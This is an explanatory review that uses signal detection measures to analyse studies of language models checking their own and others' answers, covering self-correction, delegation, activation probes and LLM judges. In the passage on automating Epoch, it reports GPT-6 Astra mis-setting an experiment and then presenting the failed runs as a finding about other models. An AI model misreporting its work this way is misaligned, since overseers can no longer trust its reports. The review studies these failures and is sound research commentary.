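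Many of the paper's results concern calibration. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, larger models had lower expected calibration error, provided the options had letters and the model saw them all before choosing. P(True) was badly calibrated when models saw no worked examples, because they gave most of their answers a probability near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and raised AUROC little, so the examples helped the models use the probability scale more than they helped them spot errors.

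Models further trained on human feedback also looked very poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by flattening the probabilities, using the same temperature of 2.5 for three different tests. On a true-or-false question, that temperature turns 99% into 86%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This suggests that the models have a lenient criterion for accepting an answer, although the fall in accuracy may have other causes too.

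The evidence on discrimination is clearest for P(IK). The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question. A model that always predicted 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

| Questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
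| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model already ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether it could answer them, but its probabilities were very poorly calibrated. It did badly at both ranking and calibration when the task was to predict the last word of a passage, because it gave nearly every question a low P(IK). AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of question generally rose with model size, so larger models were better at telling which questions they could answer.

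For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it gave a P(True) above 50%. The gap grew with model size, and they took this to mean that models improve faster at evaluating answers than at producing them. But the gap can grow without any change in sensitivity, so this comparison doesn't show whether the larger models were better critics. Suppose a model accepts (rates above 50%) 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones, which is a d′ of 1. If 10% of its answers are right, 20% of the ones it accepts are right, a gain of 10 points. If 30% of its answers are right, the same acceptance rates give 49%, a gain of 19 points.

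### Self-correction without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this method. Huang and colleagues found that the gains depended on those studies using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. When the correct answers weren't used this way, accuracy fell after the review.

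| Model and test | Questions | First answer | After two reviews | Two reviews, stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 1,319 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 1,221 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 200 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 200 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

They concluded that the models could not properly judge the correctness of their own reasoning. That may be true, but accuracy after a review doesn't establish it. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of rejected wrong answers that the model then gets right, and s the share of rejected right answers that it then gets wrong. If we count changing an answer as rejecting it, the review changes accuracy by

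(1 − p) × H × r − p × F × s

For GPT-4 on school maths, p is 0.955. If r and s are both one half, and GPT-4 has critic A's hit and false-alarm rates of 0.84 and 0.16 (a d′ of about 2), the review repairs 1.9% of all answers and spoils 7.6%, a net loss of nearly 6 points. GPT-4 actually lost 6.5 points. A fairly sensitive critic could therefore have produced this result, because there were so few wrong answers to catch and so many right ones to spoil. With a more lenient criterion, rejecting 1% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones, the same critic would have gained about 0.4 points. So for GPT-4 the experiment can't distinguish poor sensitivity from a criterion that was too strict for the task.

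GPT-3.5's common-sense result is more informative about the criterion. Accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after the first review, so the model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. It was far too quick to reject answers, whatever its sensitivity. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often looked relevant, and that the request for a review pushed the model towards choosing another one.

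The wording of the review prompt also made a large difference. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got 62.0% of school maths problems right at first. One review prompt lowered this to 43.5% and another to 58.0%. On common-sense questions, the second prompt lowered accuracy more than the first. We would expect differences like these if the prompts moved the model's threshold, though they could also have changed how well it reviewed its answers.

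Telling a model that its answer is wrong also helps less than it seems from the last column. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors in two tries, but on a question with five options, a model that guessed without repeating an answer would fix half.

Having models criticise each other was less accurate than taking a majority vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated school maths problems for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, answered 83.0% correctly, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers.

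Tyen and colleagues (2023) separated finding an error from fixing it. Models did much better at correcting a flawed chain of reasoning when told where the mistake was, but they could not reliably find it themselves, even in simple cases. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites this inability to find mistakes as a main reason why self-correction fails. The failure may reflect poor sensitivity to errors, but a model that seldom reports any mistake would get a similar score. Naming the faulty step is also harder than rejecting the answer, so a model may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the error.

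Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that models choosing among several of their own answers weren't reliably more accurate than models producing one answer. Choosing between answers doesn't require a threshold for rejecting them, so leniency can't explain the result, and poor sensitivity becomes a more likely explanation. But even a perfect critic can't choose a right answer if all of the model's answers are wrong.

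### What reasoning models changed

Those experiments used models that answered immediately or after a short chain of reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer and often go back to check a step. Much of their self-correction therefore happens before they give an answer. The older results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 don't show that a current model would lose accuracy by checking its work.

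In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking by planting mistakes. They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. All four are open models well behind the current best. For each maths problem, GPT-5 wrote an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, which the researchers put at the start of the model's reasoning before letting the model continue.

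Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of school maths problems and 82% of harder competition problems. The R1 models did so in under 6% of the school problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of those problems, their reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was right. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, and the model then correctly answered $18.

The model might have remembered the answer from its training, or ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern with newly written problems, and also when they hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning, which makes both explanations less likely. The result still doesn't show that the model classified the step as an error, since it may have redone a sum correctly without registering a conflict. Without verdicts, we can't compute a hit rate or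 a false-alarm rate, so the result doesn't measure sensitivity or criterion. It does show that a critic's written reasoning can be a poor guide to which errors affected its answer.

Silent recovery was rare when nobody had planted an error. Phan and colleagues found it in 1.9% of all school maths problems for the smallest R1 model, and in under 1% of problems everywhere else. These shares are low partly because most of the reasoning was correct, which left nothing to recover from. The smallest R1 model's reasoning ended wrongly in 17.5% of the school maths problems, so it recovered from about 11% of its own failures, still far below the rate for planted errors.

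This difference suggests that the models were less sensitive to their own mistakes than to GPT-5's, but we would expect a lower recovery rate for natural errors even if the models checked both kinds of text equally well. A natural error that remains at the end has already survived any checks the model made along the way, and the planted slips were unusually simple.

Adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop thinking helped all four models recover from planted errors. Without it, they had evidently not used all the evidence they could get. But the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon sound reasoning, because the reasoning always began with an error.

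### The same mistake under another name

Planted errors and natural errors differ in difficulty as well as in who made them. Tsui (2025) controlled for difficulty by placing the same mistake in the model's own text and in a user's message. Models often corrected the mistake in the user's message but not in their own text.

Since the mistake is the same, the model can't be missing it for lack of knowledge. A natural explanation is that it applies a more lenient criterion to its own text, but it may also be worse at telling right statements from wrong ones there. Suppose a model rejects 80% of a user's wrong statements and 20% of the user's right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.7, but rejects only 40% of the wrong statements in its own text. If it also rejects just 3% of its own right statements, its d′ is nearly unchanged at 1.6 and only its criterion has moved. If it still rejects 20% of them,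 its d′ has fallen to 0.6. To distinguish these cases, the test needs right statements as well as wrong ones, both in the user's text and in the model's own.

Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers are especially hard for it to judge because the wrong ones are close to what the model treats as right. Their evidence was a looser comparison, in which answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong. But this was true for judges of every size, including the smallest, so the answers may have been easier to sort simply because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. The result concerns sensitivity, but it doesn't show that models are especially bad at judging their own answers.

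In experiments, people were better at rejecting their own bad arguments when they thought someone else had written them. The results for language models suggest a similar pattern, but so far they show little more than that models catch a smaller share of the errors in their own text than in other text.

### Knowing when to hand a question over

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests models through their decisions instead of asking how confident they are. Models learn from human writing how people talk about confidence, so they could give plausible ratings without consulting any internal signal. In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model then gets new questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest joint score. Ackerman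 knew from an earlier run which of these new questions the model could answer.

The 17 models tended to delegate questions they would have got wrong, and newer models did this more. The effect was modest, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 at most after allowing for visible signs that a question was hard, and it varied between sets of questions. Models also relied heavily on those visible signs. P(IK) has a similar limit, since a model that predicts its own failures may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. However, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that some of the signal is specific to the model.

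Low correlations in the Delegate Game don't necessarily mean that models are poor at telling which questions they would get wrong. Ackerman notes that some models were biased against delegating, possibly because of their training on human feedback. If a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates 10% of all questions, all of which it would have got wrong, it never delegates by mistake, but the correlation between delegating and being wrong is only 0.33. The correlation depends on both the model's sensitivity (how well it separates questions it would get wrong from those it would get right) and its criterion (how readily it delegates).

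In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 avoided repeating themselves on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. The game tests whether a model can predict what it would have said, not whether it can recognise an error, because the model is told that its answer was wrong.

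### Error signals inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, may contain evidence of a mistake that does not appear in its written output. Researchers look for this evidence with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights they fit to labelled examples.

Phan and colleagues fitted probes to activations from their planted-error experiment, and these separated runs with a planted error from runs without one with AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.000. The final answers in both groups were right, so these scores don't show that the probes can detect wrong answers. The probes could have detected the clash between the reasoning and the final answer, which would be absent when a model is wrong but consistent.

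A better test of use was to add the average difference in activations between the two groups to the model's activations while it looked for errors in other solutions. On a set of maths problems, this helped models find the faulty step in about 5 percentage points more of the flawed solutions. On a set of logic problems, the share in which Qwen3-4B found the faulty step rose from 52% to 56%.

Phan and colleagues call this an improvement in error detection, and report that accuracy on flawless solutions fell slightly in a few cases. A slightly lower threshold for flagging errors could produce both results. Suppose we count finding the faulty step as a hit, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of flawless solutions before the change. If only the threshold changed, a rise in hits from 52% to 56% would increase those false alarms to only about 12%, a difference that is easy to dismiss as noise. The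 result therefore doesn't yet show whether the model became better at detecting errors or just flagged more solutions.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) directly compared internal signals with an outside judge. An AI agent that operates software for a user sometimes makes up a value the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. The detectors had to flag these invented values in actions by Qwen3-4B, a narrower task than spotting wrong answers. The researchers tested them on 303 actions from scenarios like those in training and 522 from a different collection.

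| Detector | AUROC, similar scenarios | AUROC, different scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output (token entropy) | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

The external judge is a separate model of about the same size, trained on the same examples, which reads the conversation and the action. It did much better than the probe. On this evidence, reading a model's activations with a simple formula is a worse way to catch its errors than giving the text to another model. The probe's scores show poor sensitivity, and no change of threshold would fix it. (The comparison isn't exact, because Vijayvargiya and Lokesh left out the cases in which the agent chose the wrong tool when they scored the probe and token entropy, but not when they scored the judge and the Latent Critic.)

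The Latent Critic, a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own network, did best. It was trained to change how that network processes the conversation and to name the invented value. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute its lead to access to the model's internal states. But the judge read the same text and had the same kind of extra training. The main difference is that the Latent Critic builds on the agent's own network and the judge builds on a different one. The lead also shrank with another agent, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. On different scenarios, the AUROCs were 0.649 for the Latent Critic and 0.630 for the judge, a difference well within the margin of error.

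Some of the judge's deficit probably came from a badly placed threshold, which is easy to correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of invented values it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was only 0.695 on similar scenarios, against 0.870 for the Latent Critic. Under the equal-variance model, a critic with the judge's AUROC and an unbiased threshold would score about 0.78.

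With the threshold set so that 1% of other actions triggered a false alarm, the Latent Critic caught 38.7% of the invented values, the judge 28.3% and the probe 3.8%. A company that could tolerate very few interruptions would therefore miss most of these errors, even with an AUROC of 0.966.

### Preferring one's own work

Models still have trouble judging their own output when the task is open-ended. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

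Leniency can't explain a model's choice between two pieces of work, but a bias towards its own work can. The model may recognise that the human's work is better and favour its own anyway, or it may miss the difference because it values features, such as extra detail, that Epoch's staff consider faults. The preference alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but having each model compare the other models' work with the same human work would help. If the models favour AI output whichever model produced it, they share a poor sense of quality, and if they favour only their own, they are biased.

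In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its own results contained the evidence of the mistake, but a single case can't show whether it failed to suspect the setup or suspected it and carried on.

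Greater capability may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers and sometimes more so. Such comparisons have to hold answer quality constant, because a stronger model's answer is more often the better of two, and even an unbiased model should then choose its own answer more often.

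## Is a critic perceptive or merely strict?

When a critic judges another model's work, d′ and c apply directly to its verdicts. An experiment can therefore show whether a critic lost accuracy because it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or because it became stricter. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. Most kept the answers the same and changed something else, such as the explanation that came with each answer or the way the critic received its instructions.

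### Longer accounts, more rejections

AI systems often attach an account of how they checked their work, and a common worry is that a thorough-looking account will lead a critic to accept mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this with 19 restaurant tasks built from real Yelp reviews. In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with low prices, good food and good service. The critic sees four restaurants with their price levels, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either meets every requirement or violates exactly one, and one of the reviews reveals any violation.

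Each recommendation came with no account, a four-step summary, a seven-step walkthrough of the requirements, or an eight-step walkthrough. The longest version added a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement, which was the violated one whenever the recommendation was wrong. In half of the trials, a label on each review named the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements. These are the pooled results without labels:

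| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra claim | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The critics caught nearly every error regardless of what the account claimed, so the worry was unfounded for these tasks. But they rejected many more good recommendations when the account was long. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the critics' criterion but not their sensitivity, and that accuracy fell entirely because the critics became stricter.

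The pooled figures hide large differences between models. The table gives false-alarm rates for the three critics that changed most.

| Critic | No labels, no account | No labels, longest account | Labels, no account | Labels, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically clear. With labels, both stayed flat. The five models differ in size, developer and training, so the experiment can't show what made the two Claude models steadier.

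The critics' stated reasons explain part of the pattern. Without labels, the critic complained in about 60% of false alarms that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint, but the three critics in the table still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts got longer. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the critic treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it.

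Chen and colleagues think the critics reacted to the accounts' claims of verification rather than their length. That may be right, but the accounts also grew longer as they claimed more verification. False alarms levelled off after the seven-step walkthrough, which fits either explanation.

Qwen, the worst-affected critic, had almost the same confidence in its wrong rejections as in its right acceptances. For the other critics, confidence was lower in wrong rejections than in right acceptances. The gap was clear for Gemma, 13.7 points for Opus 4.6 and 6.6 points for minimax. Part of a gap may only mean that a model is less confident in all its rejections, right or wrong. A company that wanted to screen rejections would need to know whether confidence is lower in wrong rejections than in right ones.

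### What a perfect hit rate hides

The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker than it looks in the table. Each row rests on about 285 wrong recommendations and 285 right ones. The critics missed four of the wrong ones with no account and none with a walkthrough. The d′ of 2.66 with a walkthrough can be calculated only by using the usual correction for perfect scores, which turns 285 out of 285 into 285.5 out of 286. If the critics had caught 2,850 out of 2,850, the same correction would have given a d′ of 3.3. But a critic with a true hit rate of 99% could also catch 285 in a row, and its d′ would be 2.1. The results are therefore consistent with a moderate fall in sensitivity, no change, or a large rise.

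The problem is worse for individual models. Qwen judged 57 wrong recommendations in each condition and caught all of them, both with no account and with the longest one, while its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. These rates give a d′ of 2.2 with no account and 0.7 with the longest. This fall could be as artificial as the pooled stability. Qwen's hit rate was already 100% and couldn't rise further, so any increase in false alarms would lower the computed d′. If its d′ had stayed at 2.2, qwen would have missed about one error in 20,000 with the longest account, a rate too small to measure with 57 answers. The pooled d′ stayed stable because the four misses disappeared, and gemma's reported criterion implies that three of those four were gemma's.

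The labels raise a separate doubt, because Chen and colleagues count the whole improvement from labels as a shift in the criterion, and some of it is probably a gain in sensitivity. Without a label, the critic can mistake a complaint about another restaurant's prices for evidence against the recommended restaurant, which makes right and wrong recommendations harder to tell apart. Labels should therefore improve sensitivity, and with the longest account they raise qwen's computed d′ from 0.7 to 2.0.

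The experiment shows that long accounts led to many more false alarms and almost no more hits. To find out whether they also change sensitivity, researchers would need errors that critics often miss. Chen and colleagues name hidden errors as the natural next test. Omissions are a good candidate, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that critics of clinical notes had trouble noticing what a note left out. The critics did better when they had to give a verdict on each expected fact separately.

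### Experiments with room to miss

*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) used errors that most of the critics often missed. A program wrote 300 credit memos, and the critics checked each one against six requirements, such as whether every statement of the applicant's income agreed. Of the 1,800 checks, 664 had a planted defect. The study compared a single call to a model covering all six requirements with three calls to the same model covering two each. Developers often recommend splitting work this way because they expect it to improve the review. The d′ and c in the table follow from the hit and false-alarm rates.

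| Critic | Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | One call | 0.613 | 0.160 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Three calls | 0.733 | 0.254 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | One call | 0.792 | 0.047 | 2.49 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Three calls | 0.834 | 0.076 | 2.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | One call | 0.825 | 0.013 | 3.16 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Three calls | 0.877 | 0.025 | 3.12 | 0.40 |

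Splitting the work made all three critics quicker to reject, and d′ hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the hit rates would think the team of three was more perceptive. (A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised no false alarms at all in a single call, so Liu left it out of this analysis.)

This is better evidence than the restaurant tasks provide, because no rate in the table is 0 or 1. But the 95% interval for Haiku's change in d′ runs from −0.33 to 0.23, so a useful improvement can't be ruled out. In 17 of the 28 false alarms that Haiku's team raised, the critic quoted a sentence that was defective, but the defect fell under a requirement assigned to another call. Only one of the single call's 15 false alarms was like this. If these don't count as false alarms, splitting the work raises Haiku's d′ from about 3.2 to 3.5, and the team looks more perceptive than the single call. The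 counts are small, but they show that whether a critic looks perceptive or merely strict can depend on what the evaluator counts as an error.

The result also depended on an instruction to decide each requirement once and not revisit it. On 100 memos without that instruction, splitting the work gave Qwen3.5 27B almost no extra hits and 12 points more false alarms. Liu counted calls that ran out of space before giving a verdict as errors, but the increase was still 8 points without them, so splitting the work worsened the model's judgement rather than only making it stricter.

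Asking the same question several times seems to improve sensitivity more. When Liu ran Haiku's single call three times and took the majority verdict, the hit rate was 0.843 and the false-alarm rate was 0.003, which gives a d′ of about 3.7. An improvement makes sense, because repeated calls average out some of the randomness in a critic's verdicts. But the estimate depends on very few false alarms, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

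Strictness can also fall without anyone intending it. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three open models judged step-by-step maths solutions. In some conversations, the model had already checked a different solution and been through a round of repairing it. This history lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an equally long exchange about something else. False alarms fell for every model and for all five wordings of the instructions.

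The researchers then compared hits and false alarms with those from conversations that had no history. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of the rises remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. No change in d′, the measure of sensitivity, remained significant, but the test for d′ is only half as precise. The criterion is half the sum of two z-scores and d′ is their full difference, so when the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of d′ is exactly twice that of the criterion. The estimated changes in d′ were positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri rightly do not claim that sensitivity stayed the same.

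The two Qwen models gave a cleaner result when they could reason at length before answering. Their d′ changed by less than 0.01, with intervals that exclude changes much above 0.09, while c rose by 0.09 in one model and 0.06 in the other. But the effect isn't universal. The researchers excluded two models whose false-alarm rates didn't respond to instructions about strictness, and one of them raised more false alarms after the repair.

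Some things that change a critic's strictness also change its sensitivity. Cacioli tested whether changing a model's temperature acts as a criterion shift, altering only strictness, when the model answers factual questions. He warned that it might not, because temperature also affects which answer the model gives. Raising the temperature changed both strictness and sensitivity.

### How far critics differ in strictness

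Critics with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to 600 very hard questions with the correct answers in view. Every combination of model and prompt was between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. But on 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' mistakes were all misses and others' were all false alarms. Misses made up 81% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one.

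Vaugrante and Hagendorff use "leniency" to mean the share of a critic's errors that are misses, or wrong answers it accepted. This share depends partly on how many of the answers are wrong, so it doesn't measure the critic's criterion, which is how readily it accepts an answer. A critic that errs on 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones has no response bias, yet if 80% of the answers are wrong, 80% of its errors will be misses. The comparisons between critics still hold because they all marked the same answers, but the percentages would mean little on a different set.

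*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a critic whose errors were nearly all too lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether short science answers contained the points on a list. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its accuracy of 95% does not show which way the errors went, and Zhu recommends reporting both error rates.

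Models differ even more in their marks than in their verdicts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 models as essay markers. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart, although the models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every mark doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't detect severity. Replacing a model with another version shifted severity by up to 133 points, so a company with a fixed pass mark should recheck it after every update.

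Critics can also become more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), plausible explanations made critics readier to accept answers but did not clearly change their average sensitivity. Developers can also change strictness deliberately. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) located a signal for strictness in models' activations and adjusted it without retraining. Applying the same adjustment to every answer improved either the detection of errors or the acceptance of correct work, but worsened the other. To improve on that trade-off, the researchers had to choose which answers and paragraphs to intervene on.

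### Balanced accuracy still depends on the criterion

Many evaluators replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct acceptance, (H + 1 − F)/2. It doesn't change with the share of answers that are wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make a good case for it when the critic's job is to compare generators. If a share x of a generator's answers is wrong, the critic rejects a share

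y = Hx + F(1 − x)

When the true error rates of two generators differ by Δx, the critic's rejection rates differ by (H − F)Δx. If H − F = 0.5, the difference in rejection rates is half the true difference, whether the critic is insensitive or badly biased. Balanced accuracy ranks critics the same way as H − F, so it is a suitable measure for critics used to compare generators.

That doesn't make it a measure of how perceptive a critic is. Under the equal-variance model,

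balanced accuracy = ½[Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

which is highest when c = 0. A critic with a d′ of 2.42 scores 89% at that point, 80% with a c of −0.94 and 67% with a c of −1.59. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, so their drop from 0.80 to 0.70 was already a drop in balanced accuracy.

Bias can also make a critic's improvement look larger than it is. In the experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and six of the increases were statistically clear. One model, Ministral, had been far too strict, with a false-alarm rate of 69%, and gained 2.6 points. Moving its threshold by the observed amount, with d′ held constant, would have produced about 2.3 of those points. Models with opposite biases can also have similar balanced accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes two models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 at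 deciding when to use a tool, although one rarely used it and the other used it on most examples.

An example from Collot and colleagues shows how ranking judges by balanced accuracy can lead to the wrong choice. Judge A catches 25% of violations and raises false alarms on 2.5% of acceptable responses. Judge B catches 20% and raises no false alarms in 800 acceptable responses. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%. But with the usual correction for zero false alarms, d′ is 1.3 for A and 2.4 for B. Even if B's true false-alarm rate were 0.4%, its d′ would be 1.8. If B gives graded scores, its users could lower its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as A. Under the equal-variance model, with a d′ of 2.4, B would then catch about two thirds of the violations.

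Collot and colleagues recommend using separate labelled data to set each judge's threshold where balanced accuracy is highest. If evaluators do this for every critic before comparing them, strictness mostly stops affecting the results, because the highest achievable balanced accuracy, Φ(d′/2), depends only on sensitivity (d′). But many critics give only an accept-or-reject verdict, which has no threshold to adjust.

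### Choosing a criterion by its costs

Users may need a strict critic if missing a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. With no account attached, the critics in Chen and colleagues would miss 7 wrong recommendations and reject 195 right ones, making 202 errors. With the walkthrough, they would miss none and reject 300 right ones, making 300 errors. The walkthrough prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

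That figure depends heavily on how common errors are. Liu gives the general rule. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. A change that raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF pays when

M/A > (ΔF/ΔH) × (1 − p)/p

If only 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the break-even ratio for the walkthrough would be 135 instead of 15. The ratio is also based on only four misses, and it differs between critics. For gemma, going from no account to the longest would be worthwhile once a miss was about four times as bad as a false alarm. For qwen, which caught every wrong recommendation in both conditions, the longest account would only add false alarms.

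The equal-variance model also gives the best criterion directly. A critic should reject when its suspicion exceeds A/(A + M), and the evidence changes the odds that an answer is wrong by a factor of e to the power d′x, where x is the distance from the midpoint between the curves. Setting the two equal gives

best c = ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)] / d′

If right and wrong answers are equally common and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion (c) is zero. At that criterion, a critic with the pooled d′ of 2.42 would make about 113 errors per 1,000 recommendations. Even without an account, these critics had a c of −0.94, which is too strict under those conditions but would suit a user for whom a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. With the walkthrough, c was −1.59, which would suit a user for whom a miss is 50 to 70 times as bad, depending on which of the uncertain d′ values is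 used.

The software firm in the earlier example loses $1,900 on each miss and $100 on each false alarm. Its best criterion for this critic is −1.22 if half of the code is faulty, but only −0.31 if a tenth is. A firm that tuned its critic on a balanced test set and then used it on mostly sound code would therefore reject far too much.

Changing how the calls are arranged can also reduce the combined harm from misses and false alarms, as moving the threshold can. Liu compared the arrangements for memos in which 2% of the checks involve a defect. A majority vote over three calls worked best as long as a miss was less harmful than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that, the best option was to reject whenever any of the three calls rejected. Splitting the requirements among three calls was never the best option at any ratio Liu tried.

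## The view that a critic can judge only what it can solve

Changing the threshold doesn't help a critic that has no evidence about whether an answer is right. A critic can get that evidence by comparing the answer with a reference solution, but if there isn't one, it has only the question, the answer and its own knowledge. Some researchers argue that it must then solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one it was given, so it can judge only what it can solve.

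The argument is strongest for short answers. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally fluent replies to a question about the capital of Australia, and nothing in either word shows whether it is right, so a critic that doesn't know the capital has nothing to check.

### A critic that solves and compares

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned this view into a mathematical model. (They are a different team from the one that ran the restaurant tasks.) Let s be the probability that the critic solves a question correctly, and k the number of possible answers. The model makes three assumptions:

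1. The critic works out its own answer independently of the one it is judging.
2. When it gets the question wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. It accepts the answer in front of it if the two match, and rejects it otherwise.

A right answer matches the critic's own only if the critic has solved the question. The critic therefore rejects right answers at the rate

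F = 1 − s

A wrong answer matches only if the critic has made the same mistake. It makes some mistake with probability 1 − s, and it is the same mistake in one case out of k − 1, so

H = 1 − (1 − s)/(k − 1)

For bare verdicts the AUROC is (H + 1 − F)/2, which gives

AUROC = ½ + (sk − 1)/(2(k − 1))

For example, a critic that solves 70% of four-option questions would reject 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.80 and a d′ of about 1.81. If it solved only 25%, no better than guessing, its AUROC would be 0.5. When answers are free text, k is very large and two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the formula tends to (1 + s)/2, or 0.85 for the critic that solves 70%.

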